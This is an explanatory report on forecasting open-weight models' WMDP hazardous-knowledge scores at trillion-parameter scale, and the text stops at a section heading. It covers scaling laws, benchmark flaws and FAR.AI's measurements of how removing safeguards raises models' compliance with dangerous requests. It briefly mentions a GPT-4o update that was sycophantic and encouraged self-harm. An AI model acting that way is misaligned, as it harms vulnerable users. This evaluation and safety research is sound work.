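# Projecting hazardous-knowledge scores of open-weight AI models to larger models

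## Why hazard scores are projected to larger models

A hazard score is a language model's result on a test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, such as how to alter a pathogen or break into a computer network. Researchers have given such tests to models with about 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the usual measure of a model's size), and the larger models have generally scored higher. Developers have since released models with more than a trillion parameters. To estimate how a model with one trillion or ten trillion parameters would score, researchers fit a curve to the existing scores and extend it past the largest model tested.

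### Parameters, training and scaling laws

Given any stretch of text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next token. A token is a word or part of one. The numbers the model uses to compute these probabilities are called parameters, or weights. Training runs the model over trillions of tokens and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly, so that the tokens that actually came next get a higher probability. Anything the model learns about chemistry or French verbs is stored in its parameters.

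An open-weight model is one whose parameters are published, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The files are large but portable. Ergo, which Amazon released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters. They take up 2.22 terabytes at two bytes each, or 626 gigabytes in a compressed version, according to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*. The compressed version fits on an ordinary hard drive, though running the model takes much more hardware.

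During training, developers track the loss, a number that is high when the model gave little probability to the token that came next and low when it gave a lot. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, describe how regularly the loss falls as models grow. With both axes logarithmic, loss against size comes out very nearly as a straight line over several orders of magnitude. That is a power law:

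$$L(N) = a\,N^{-b}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Every tenfold increase in $N$ multiplies the loss by the same factor, $10^{-b}$. A scaling law is a fitted formula like this one that relates a model's loss or score to its size, its data or the computation spent on training. The formula holds only if data and computation grow along with the model, because a shortage of any one of the three limits the improvement from increasing the others.

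The scaling law predicts average loss over a very broad body of text, and any single ability accounts for a tiny part of it. Ganguli and colleagues mainly argue that one ability can improve abruptly while average loss falls smoothly. This matters for hazard scores because dangerous virology makes up very little of that text.

It also matters how far the curve extends beyond the measured models. Estimating the score of a 100-billion-parameter model is interpolation, because there are measured models on both sides, while estimating the score of a one-trillion-parameter model is extrapolation, because no model that large has been measured. Scaling laws work in ratios, so it makes sense to measure the distance in factors of ten. The measured models range from 1 to 405 billion parameters, which is 2.6 factors of ten. One trillion is another 0.4 beyond the largest measured model, which is modest.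 Ten trillion is 1.4 beyond it, more than half the width of the measured range.

Projecting scores over such a distance can miss a sudden jump in ability. Ganguli and colleagues report that versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. A line fitted only to the small models would have predicted accuracy near zero at 175 billion, a size about 29 times larger. The step from 405 billion to ten trillion is a similar one, a factor of 25. A long flat stretch before a jump is less of a concern for hazard scores, which are already well above their minimum at sizes people have measured, but the rate at which they rise could still change.

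### The WMDP benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, marked in a fixed way so that different models' results are comparable. Most of the curves discussed here are based on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built it with the data company Scale AI and a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, technical consultants and industry partners (Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*). The first release had 4,157 questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes in full a version with 3,668 questions, which cost more than $200,000 to develop.

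Those questions fall into three very unequal parts:

- Biology has 1,273 questions, on topics such as virology, the history of biological weapons and research that makes pathogens more transmissible.
- Cybersecurity has 1,987, covering an attack from scouting the target to keeping control of it afterwards, with most weight on finding vulnerabilities and writing code that exploits them.
- Chemistry has 408, on obtaining, making, purifying, testing and deploying dangerous compounds, and on avoiding detection.

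Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. That floor makes raw percentages look more impressive than they are. Suppose a model knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest. Its score is then

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

A score of 44% is about what a model would get if it could answer a quarter of the questions and guessed at random on the rest. This estimate is crude, because a model can sometimes rule out a wrong option before guessing, but it is roughly right.

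Li and colleagues score a model by giving it each question with no worked examples and checking which of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the next token. The model therefore cannot write out its reasoning or refuse to answer. A model with strict safety training can get the same score as one with none, provided the training changed only what the model will write.

Li and colleagues designed their questions so that nobody could build a weapon from the answers, because a public list of real weapons questions would itself help an attacker. The questions cover knowledge that comes before the dangerous part, is closely related to it, or forms one component of it. One sample question asks which mutation often arises when poliovirus adapts to growth in cell culture. The answer is harmless by itself, but whoever knows it has probably read a good deal of virology. At least two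 experts from different organisations checked every question. In biology and chemistry, two further specialists looked for sensitive content, and outside lawyers helped to assess the set against US export-control rules.

To test whether scores on the public questions track hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, scored about as well on these as on the public ones. They then applied unlearning, a technique that alters a model's parameters to remove particular knowledge, and the two scores fell together. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one small model in one subject, and they don't show whether the two scores would still agree for a model hundreds of times larger.

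The same paper contains an early and very short hazard curve. The pooled column below is the average of the three separate scores, weighted by number of questions.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B (7 billion parameters) | 63.7% | 44.0% | 45.8% | 51.0% |
| Yi-34B (34 billion) | 75.3% | 49.7% | 58.6% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4 (closed) | 82.2% | 55.3% | 64.7% | 65.7% |

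The larger of the two open-weight models scores higher in every subject, but the models also differ in developer and training data. Pooled WMDP accuracy can be misleading because cybersecurity supplies 54% of the questions and so makes up more than half of any projection of the pooled score. Cybersecurity also has the lowest scores, which lowers the total. GPT-4's pooled accuracy is a middling 65.7%, but its biology score is higher and has much less room to rise.

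### Why developers need a forecast

Instead of projecting a large model's hazard score, a developer could train the model and test it. This is workable for a closed model, which customers reach only through the company's servers, even when the tests miss something. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives the example of Anthropic, which found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic could do this because it oversees the system the models run on.

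A developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm. Its open-weight gpt-oss-120b has had more than 3 million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If that model had turned out to be dangerous, OpenAI could have taken down its own copy but not the others. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. They can switch off any filter that sits outside the model, and a modest amount of further training can stop the model from refusing requests. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have modified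 to remove refusals.

So the judgement has to come before release. In 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing because the model had become much better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Testing a finished model gives better evidence than any projection, so there would be little reason to project scores if release were the only decision.

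Some decisions come earlier, however, and the most important is probably what to leave out of the training text. Casper and colleagues point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in the initial long training run, and that removing it afterwards is hard. In the WMDP experiments, unlearning cut Yi-34B's biology score from 75.3% to 30.7%, close to guessing, while its score on a general-knowledge test barely changed. But when Li and colleagues ran a similar procedure on another model and then trained it further on cybersecurity text, its cybersecurity score recovered. Anyone with the weights can do the same. Filtering the text beforehand looks more durable, although results are mixed: several teams have greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks this way, while one attempt with gpt-oss had no useful effect. Developers may not discover that a filter has failed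 until the end of the run, when fixing it means retraining from scratch. A developer deciding whether to filter, and how strictly, would like to know what the unfiltered model would score, but before training can only project it.

Projections based on size can also miss gains from later training. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the shorter training that follows the main run. The underlying model and parameter count are the same, so a projection based on size would have given both models the same score. Yet on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4, and Z.ai writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected." These are the company's own measurements, and they concern the ability to carry out attacks, whereas WMDP's questions test knowledge about them.

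### Open-weight models beyond 405 billion parameters

When 405 billion parameters was the top of the measured range, a forecast for a trillion was untestable by anyone outside a few companies. That has changed. These were among the leading open-weight models in early December 2026:

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Multiple of 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 6.9 |
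| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 4.0 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1.1 trillion | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI | 1.05 trillion | 2.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 753 billion | 1.9 |

The parameter count for Kimi K3 comes from its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that the company published the weights on 27 July and called the model the first open one in the three-trillion class. It may not be Moonshot's newest model, since Amazon's launch text for Ergo already includes comparisons with a Kimi K3.1 Pro. The count for V4 Pro comes from DeepSeek's model card, and the count for Mistral Large 4 comes from the product page, Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that Mistral had put those weights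 on Hugging Face by 29 October, after three extra weeks of training that raised the model's coding and cyber-defence scores. Ergo followed on 1 December, and its size comes from Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026). Two counts are in circulation for GLM-5.3. Z.ai's headline figure for the GLM-5 line is 744 billion, as SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* explains, and the count in the released files is 753 billion.

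All five models use only 40 to 104 billion of their parameters on any one token, so by that measure each is smaller than a 405-billion-parameter model that uses all of its parameters on every token.

Anyone with enough hardware can now test a model of 753 billion or 2.8 trillion parameters on WMDP's questions and compare the result with what a curve fitted to smaller models predicted. No model in the table can be used to test a forecast for ten trillion parameters, which is 3.6 times the size of Kimi K3.

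### Score, extraction and harm

People who project hazard scores may have any of three quantities in mind, and they can easily switch between them without noticing.

The narrowest question is what percentage of WMDP's questions a ten-trillion-parameter model will get right. Anyone could check the answer on the day such a model came out.

A forecaster may instead care about what a person could extract from the model. Someone with bad intentions needs written instructions, answers to follow-up questions and help when a step fails, not answers to multiple-choice questions. The model may refuse to give any of this help until somebody removes its safeguards. The research organisation FAR.AI tries to capture part of this by multiplying WMDP accuracy by the share of dangerous requests that a model answers. Even a model that answers every request may not help much. Li and colleagues treat a low WMDP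 score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help, but they warn that a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. A score can also understate how much help a user could get, because search tools or further training may add to what the model can provide.

Developers' risk frameworks exist to assess the risk of harm, which depends on more than what a model knows. It also depends on who wants to do damage, what materials, equipment and laboratory skill they have, and who is likely to stop them. A common objection to tests like WMDP is that reagents and equipment are the true bottleneck in making a biological weapon, so extra knowledge changes little. Li and colleagues reply that automated and outsourced laboratory work may ease that bottleneck, that some knowledge, such as weak points in the screening of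 DNA orders, helps people get around it directly, and that knowing about worse pathogens raises the expected damage even if obtaining them stays hard. These are good reasons to think that knowledge matters, but they don't establish how much a given rise in test score changes the probability of an attack. A rise from 60% to 70% on WMDP might change nothing if the people concerned cannot get the materials anyway, or a great deal if the model's new knowledge includes what they lacked.

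## The measured curves in Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5

The three models in the WMDP paper make a very short hazard curve, but FAR.AI has since measured two longer ones. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested ten open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, five from Meta's Llama-3 family and five from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer releases under one name. The Llama models, however, come from three separate releases and did not all have the same training.

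The study examines how much more dangerous an open-weight model becomes when someone removes its safeguards. It does not fit a formula to the scores or forecast scores for larger models. Its only comment on models with more than a trillion parameters is that better software could let people run the same tests on them.

### How the study measured knowledge and compliance

Dombrowski and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP. Like Li and colleagues, they took the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer, so refusals don't affect the score.

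The team also wanted to measure the compliance rate, the share of dangerous requests that a model answers instead of refusing. WMDP isn't suited to this because its questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. Existing collections of harmful requests mostly concern ordinary crime, so the team made a new one. One language model listed topics in biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks and wrote open-ended questions on each, and a second model discarded the questions it classed as safe. That left 1,111 requests, of which 283 were on biology, 312 on chemistry and 516 on cybersecurity.

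Each tested model replied to every request. StrongREJECT, an automated judge that runs on a language model, classified each reply as compliance or refusal. The team chose this judge because its scores agree closely with human ratings of harmfulness. But the requests have no answer key, so a fluent reply full of mistakes can still count as compliance.

### Accuracy at each size

The table gives WMDP accuracy for the models as their developers released them, where "B" means billions of parameters. It has eleven rows because the team also tested an older 70B Llama, which they left off their charts since it overlapped with the newer one.

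| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 57% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 66% | 46% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 73% | 53% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 83% | 67% | 56% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 82% | 65% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 85% | 73% | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 51% | 37% | 34% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 67% | 44% | 41% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 75% | 50% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 81% | 61% | 61% |
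| Qwen-2.5 72B | 84% | 64% | 63% |

Within each family, scores in all three subjects rise with every increase in model size. The study's text gives the Llama biology range as about 55% to 85%, slightly rounded from the 57% and 85% in its detailed results.

Scores keep rising with model size, and Dombrowski and colleagues describe the scaling as consistent, but the gains in biology shrink. Llama gains 16 points between 1B and 8B, 9 or 10 between 8B and 70B, and only 2 or 3 between 70B and 405B. The last increase in size is a bit smaller (about sixfold, against eightfold and ninefold), but that explains little of the slowdown. Cybersecurity slows much less, with gains of 10 points, then 10 or 11, then 5 or 6.

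Size also leaves a good deal of the difference in scores unexplained. Qwen-2.5 72B matches Llama-3.1 405B in cybersecurity with less than a fifth of the parameters, but in chemistry it is no better than the 70B Llamas. A curve through the Llama scores would have underestimated Qwen's cybersecurity score and slightly overestimated its chemistry score. The authors say that two families are too few to show that the pattern holds generally.

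Some of the smaller differences may be noise. With 1,273 biology questions, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about 2 points either way at the 95% confidence level. Chemistry has only 408 questions, so the margin for a score of 64% is about 5 points.

### Compliance with and without safeguards

With their safeguards in place, most of the Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. The 70B models were the exceptions. Llama-3.3 70B complied with 18% of the biology requests, 21% of the chemistry requests and 12% of the cybersecurity requests, and the older Llama-3.1 70B complied with 39%, 41% and 19%. The 405B model complied with 3% of the biology requests, so compliance shows no clear trend with size.

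As released, the Qwen models were far more likely to comply than the Llama models. The two smallest Qwen models answered about three quarters of the biology requests and the two largest about a fifth, so the small models had only weak safeguards to remove.

The team then removed the safeguards in several ways and repeated the tests. Compliance rose to as much as 95% according to the study's summary of the Llama results, and to 100% in a few of the detailed results. Most changes in WMDP accuracy were tiny. In biology, no version of any Llama model differed from the original by more than 3 points. Some shifts elsewhere were larger, such as a fall from 63% to 54% in cybersecurity for one version of Qwen-2.5 72B. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that these safeguards change what a model will write but leave its knowledge in place. Forecasters can therefore treat the accuracy of the ordinary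 released model as a fair guide to the modified model's knowledge.

Accuracy does not measure how well a model writes answers, and a small model can apparently get noticeably worse at this while still picking the right letter. The team asked each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had another language model rate the written answers. The rating fell from 0.80 to 0.58 for one modified version of the 1B Llama, while its WMDP biology accuracy stayed at 57%. The same kind of modification lowered the 405B model's rating much less, from 0.97 to 0.92.

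The study's models had fairly ordinary safety training. The authors say it is unclear how large the effect would be for models with safeguards designed to survive tampering, but they cite later work that found such safeguards fairly brittle too.

### Taking the product apart

To combine the two measurements, Dombrowski and colleagues multiply WMDP accuracy $a$ by the compliance rate $c$. They use the result as an estimate of effective dangerous capability, a model's capacity to give accurate and usable answers to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference that removing the safeguards makes:

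$$E = a \times c, \qquad G = E_{\text{removed}} - E_{\text{intact}}$$

A direct test would put realistic dangerous requests to the model and check the replies against expert answers. The authors know of no such test, and publishing one would itself be hazardous. The product they calculate equals the share of dangerous requests answered correctly only if the model is as accurate on those requests as on WMDP's harmless questions. They acknowledge that the model may be less accurate on dangerous requests, which would make the product too high.

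The team carried out three kinds of safeguard removal at all five Llama sizes. These are the biology figures for the kind that they use in their main chart of the safety gap:

| Model | $E$, safeguards intact | $E$, safeguards removed | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.57 × 0.02 = 0.01 | 0.57 × 0.58 = 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3B | 0.66 × 0.03 = 0.02 | 0.67 × 0.70 = 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8B | 0.73 × 0.00 = 0.00 | 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53 | 0.53 |
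| 70B (Llama-3.3) | 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.15 | 0.82 × 0.78 = 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405B | 0.85 × 0.03 = 0.03 | 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 | 0.65 |

The study's main finding is that the safety gap widens with model size. The gap does widen overall, but it dips at 70B because that model already complied fairly often with its safeguards on.

The doubling in the third column, from 0.33 to 0.68, overstates the growth in dangerous knowledge. Accuracy rose by a factor of 1.5 and compliance by a factor of 1.4, so nearly half of the increase (on a logarithmic scale) came from compliance. The modified 1B model still refused or failed to answer 42% of the requests. That rate reflects how well the modification worked on a small model and has little to do with how much biology the model knows.

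By the same method, the gap between the Qwen family's scores with safeguards removed and with safeguards intact grows from 0.03 at 1.5B to 0.60 at 72B. More than half of this growth comes from better refusals in the original models, so the gap overstates the increase in danger. Effective dangerous capability with safeguards removed rose only from 0.53 to 0.77, while the score with safeguards intact fell from 0.50 to 0.18 because the larger models refused more.

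Compliance also cannot rise above 100%. If every model were made to comply with 95% of requests, for example, the 1B Llama would score 0.57 × 0.95 = 0.54 and the 405B model would score 0.81. All the remaining difference would come from accuracy, so the safety gap would be little more than the accuracy curve multiplied by a constant. A forecaster of modified models could therefore just project accuracy and assume that compliance will be near its maximum.

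A model that knows nothing and guesses every time would score 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.24 on the same assumption, which is an odd amount of effective dangerous capability for total ignorance. The correction for guessing, $(a - 0.25)/0.75$, removes this floor. It makes the rise look steeper:

| Llama, 1B to 405B | Raw accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.57 to 0.85 (1.5 times) | 0.43 to 0.80 (1.9 times) |
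| Chemistry | 0.40 to 0.73 (1.8 times) | 0.20 to 0.64 (3.2 times) |
| Cybersecurity | 0.36 to 0.62 (1.7 times) | 0.15 to 0.49 (3.4 times) |

Starting from the rounded 55%, the corrected biology score doubles exactly, from 0.40 to 0.80. These ratios show that a statement like "knowledge rose by half" depends heavily on which score is treated as zero, but they don't measure how many times more dangerous the larger model is. An error of a point or two would also change the chemistry and cybersecurity ratios a lot, because the smallest model's scores are so close to the guessing floor.

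### Questions a model can answer without the knowledge

A model without the knowledge can often do better than the random guessing among four options that the correction assumes. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) gave three open-weight models the answer options from WMDP's biology questions without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%, where chance is 25%. All three chose the right answer on 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.8%), compared with about 20 expected if they had guessed independently at random.

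One cue is length. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) had put the figure at 42%, and reported that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct when they appear. The cybersecurity questions may have similar problems, though there is less evidence for this. From a sample of 28, *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) highlights a question about the purpose of a setting called "max_len", where the right answer is that it sets a maximum length.

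O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone and kept the other 868 as a cleaned subset. A 6.9B model they had trained scored 52.8% on the full set, 73.3% on the shortcut questions and 43.2% on the cleaned subset. Including the shortcut questions therefore raised its score by nearly ten points.

Some of the 405 questions may still test knowledge, because a model might infer the question from its four options and then answer it from real knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question whose options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model could pick the can through a shortcut, because it is the only drink, or because it has inferred that the question is about recycling. *BenchMarker* counts a question as flawed only when models get it right from the options and fail to reconstruct what it asked.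 O'Brien and colleagues did not make this distinction. One of their shortcut questions is about the role of an enzyme in the influenza virus, and only one of its options correctly describes how influenza copies itself. Picking that option without seeing the question may well take some virology. So 31.8% probably overstates the share of questions that test no knowledge, at least among those that all three models got right.

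Shortcuts affect a projection more if they change the slope of the curve than if they raise the whole curve. The published Llama scores cover the full question set, so the effect on the slope has to be estimated. Even if the largest Llama got every shortcut question right, it would need about 78% on the cleaned subset to reach 85% overall. If the 1B model got 73% of the shortcut questions, like the 6.9B model above, it would need about 49% on the rest. The rise on the cleaned subset would then be 29 points, almost the same as the original 28. But if the 1B model could not use the shortcuts and scored 57% on both groups, the rise would shrink to 21 points. Either is possible, and running the 868 cleaned questions at each model size would show which is closer.

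### Wrong answer keys and contaminated training data

A model's correct answer can also be marked wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) sorts invalid questions into ambiguous ones, ones with a wrong answer key, and ones where the automatic marker rejects a correct answer because of its format. WMDP should avoid the third problem, because its scoring only compares the probabilities of four letters. It could still have the first two, even though at least two experts checked each question.

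*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors. The rate was much higher in virology, where 57% of the questions checked had some fault and 33% had a wrong answer marked as correct.

WMDP's biology questions cannot be nearly that bad, since Llama-3.1 405B agrees with 85% of the answer keys. Unless the model learned the mistakes or picked them by luck, at most 15% of the keys are wrong. But if even 6.5% were wrong, a model that knew everything would score about 93.5%, less than 9 points above the 405B model. Some of the slowdown in the biology curve could then occur because few valid questions remain that the larger models get wrong, and the slowdown would be weaker evidence of how fast their knowledge is growing.

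Contamination pushes scores the other way. It happens when the test questions end up in the training text, so that a model can memorize the answers. Li and colleagues wrote the biology questions from published scientific papers, but training on those papers isn't contamination, because a model that learns virology from them has acquired the knowledge WMDP is supposed to detect.

The older models are less likely to have memorised the WMDP questions. Llama-3.3 70B has a reported knowledge cutoff of December 2023, and WMDP became public in March 2024. O'Brien and colleagues included this Llama model for that reason in their options-only test, which leaves out the questions, and it scored highest of the three models, at 54.7%. If the reported cutoff is accurate, memorisation is unlikely to explain either that score or the model's 82% in the FAR.AI results.

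The trillion-parameter models of 2026 have no such protection, because the questions had been public for about two years when those models came out. A model that had memorised part of the test would score above a curve fitted to older models, even if it had no more knowledge of biology. *Are We Done with MMLU?* suggests one way to detect this, using questions whose answer key is wrong. A model that keeps giving the keyed answer to these questions may have seen the test, since a model with real knowledge should give a different one.

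## What counts as a larger model

In the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 curves, size is the number of parameters. That works well enough for those ten models because they are all dense, meaning they use every parameter on every token. The leading trillion-parameter open-weight models use only a small share of their parameters on each token, so the projected hazard score depends on which measure of size a forecaster chooses.

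### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks called experts. A small component called a router picks a few experts for each token, and the rest stay idle. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a model with 256 experts that sends each token to eight of them. Its total parameter count is 35.5 billion, but its active count, the number of parameters used on any one token, is only about 3 billion.

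The total count determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count determines roughly how much arithmetic it does per token. It is less clear which count should predict a score on a test of factual knowledge. Any expert can store facts, so a mixture-of-experts model has room for more facts than a dense model with the same active count. But if the router distributes tokens evenly, each expert in the model above processes only one token in 32 during training and has less chance to learn from the text. The hazard score seems most likely to fall between the forecasts from the two counts, but this is a guess based on how the models work.

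### Training compute and training loss

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, in FLOP. For a dense model the usual estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 15.6 trillion training tokens for Llama-3.1 405B, so the formula yields 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the figure Meta reports. For a mixture-of-experts model, $N$ is the active count.

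Compute reflects differences in training that a parameter count doesn't. Llama-3.1 405B has less than six times as many parameters as the largest Llama 2 model, but Meta trained it on almost nine times as much text, so training it took almost fifty times as much compute.

Ranking models by training compute can hide differences in their size, because compute treats parameters and training tokens as interchangeable. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) puts the training compute of Llama-2 7B at 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. The same calculation gives about 6.6 × 10²² FLOP for Llama-3.2 1B, because Meta trained it on far more text. The two models therefore used similar amounts of compute, although Llama-2 7B has nearly six times as many parameters in which to store facts.

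Training loss takes both quantities into account. A common form of the scaling law, which Ruan and colleagues also give, is

$$L(N,D) = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + e$$

The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the amount of training text grows. The constant $e$ is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Loss is an excellent measure of progress within one developer's experiments, but it is hard to compare across developers because it is averaged per token and developers split text into tokens differently. Developers also train on different mixtures of text, and a model trained on a lot of computer code will have a different average loss from one trained mostly on prose. Even two models with the same loss on the same text can get different hazard scores.

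### One model at several places on the curve

Suppose a developer releases a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones, which are realistic figures for 2026. The developer trained it on either 15.6 trillion tokens, as many as Llama-3.1 405B, or twice that number.

| Axis | Example model | Llama-3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1,000 billion | 405 billion | 2.5 |
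| Active parameters | 49 billion | 405 billion | 0.12 |
| Compute, 15.6 trillion tokens | 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.12 |
| Compute, 31.2 trillion tokens | 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.24 |

To match the compute of the 405B model, the developer would have to train the example model on about 129 trillion tokens.

A forecaster has to extrapolate beyond the largest Llama when using total parameters, and interpolate between the 8B and 70B Llamas when using active parameters. The next table shows the predictions from each count, based on the WMDP scores of the three Llama-3.1 models. They come from drawing straight lines between neighbouring points on a logarithmic axis and extending the last line where necessary.

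| Subject | From total parameters | From active parameters | From compute, 31.2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 86% | 81% | 83% |
| Chemistry | 76% | 65% | 68% |
| Cybersecurity | 65% | 54% | 57% |

The choice of axis moves the forecast by 5 points in biology and by 11 in both chemistry and cybersecurity. For comparison, Llama-3.1 405B beats the 70B model by 6 points in each of the latter two subjects. Biology looks less sensitive only because the Llama curve is already fairly flat there.

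These figures aren't enough to calculate the example model's loss, because the constants in the formula depend on the developer's data and methods, and researchers usually fit them to dense models. The figures also aren't enough to determine the model's general ability.

### The Llama-3 series as a size ladder

If a developer trained several models in exactly the same way at different sizes, any difference in their scores would come from size. The five Llama models that Dombrowski and colleagues plotted come from releases 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, so they differ in training as well as size.

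The two 70B models have nearly equal WMDP scores, so the choice between them hardly matters. The small models are a bigger problem. The compute column in the table below uses the formula above, with 15 trillion tokens for the 8B and 70B models.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 1.23 billion | up to 9 trillion | 6.6 × 10²² | 0.37 million |
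| Llama-3.2 3B | 3.21 billion | up to 9 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ | 0.46 million |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8 billion | over 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.46 million |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 70 billion | over 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.0 million |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 30.84 million |

The details of the two smallest models come from their model card, Meta's *Llama-3.2-1B*. Meta's card for Llama 3.1 gives the token count for the 8B and 70B models, and NVIDIA hosts a copy that includes the GPU hours. When a developer publishes only GPU hours, using them in place of compute can be badly misleading. The 405B model took about 570 times as much compute as the 1B model but only 83 times as many GPU hours.

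*Llama 3.2* (2024) explains that Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning Llama-3.1 8B, removing parts of the network and adjusting what remained. Meta then used distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, with the 8B and 70B Llamas as teachers. In addition to the actual next token used in ordinary training, the small model gets the larger model's scores for the possible next tokens, which carry much more information. Meta did this because a small model can perform better with a teacher than it could if trained from scratch.

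Distillation should therefore raise the left end of the hazard curve and make its slope shallower, while the smaller amount of training text should lower the left end and make the slope steeper. No 1B Llama was trained like the 8B model, so nobody can separate the two effects, which could be large enough to matter. The biology score rises by 16 points from the 1B to the 8B model, or about 20 points per tenfold increase in parameters. If distillation added 5 points to the 1B model's score, the slope without it would have been about 26 points per tenfold increase.

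Plotting scores against training compute instead of parameters helps only partly, because no single compute figure describes a distilled model well. The slope between the same two models falls to about 15 points per tenfold increase, since they are further apart in compute than in parameters. But this leaves out the compute used to train the 8B model from which Meta pruned the 1B model. Including it brings the 1B model's total to about 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than the 8B model's.

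A forecaster can avoid most of this by using only the three Llama-3.1 models. Their biology scores rise by 12 points from 8B to 405B, or 7 points per tenfold increase in parameters, compared with 11 per tenfold increase across the full series from 1B to 405B. If the 7-point rate continued, a straight line with the 11-point slope would overestimate the scores of larger models. Biology gains also slow within the three models, so mixing releases did not cause the slowdown. However, three points spanning about a 50-fold range in parameters are very little data for fitting a curve.

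Mixed ladders may become common, because any developer with a strong large model has a reason to use it to improve and distill smaller ones. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* promoted the 405B model partly for this purpose.

### Size across model families

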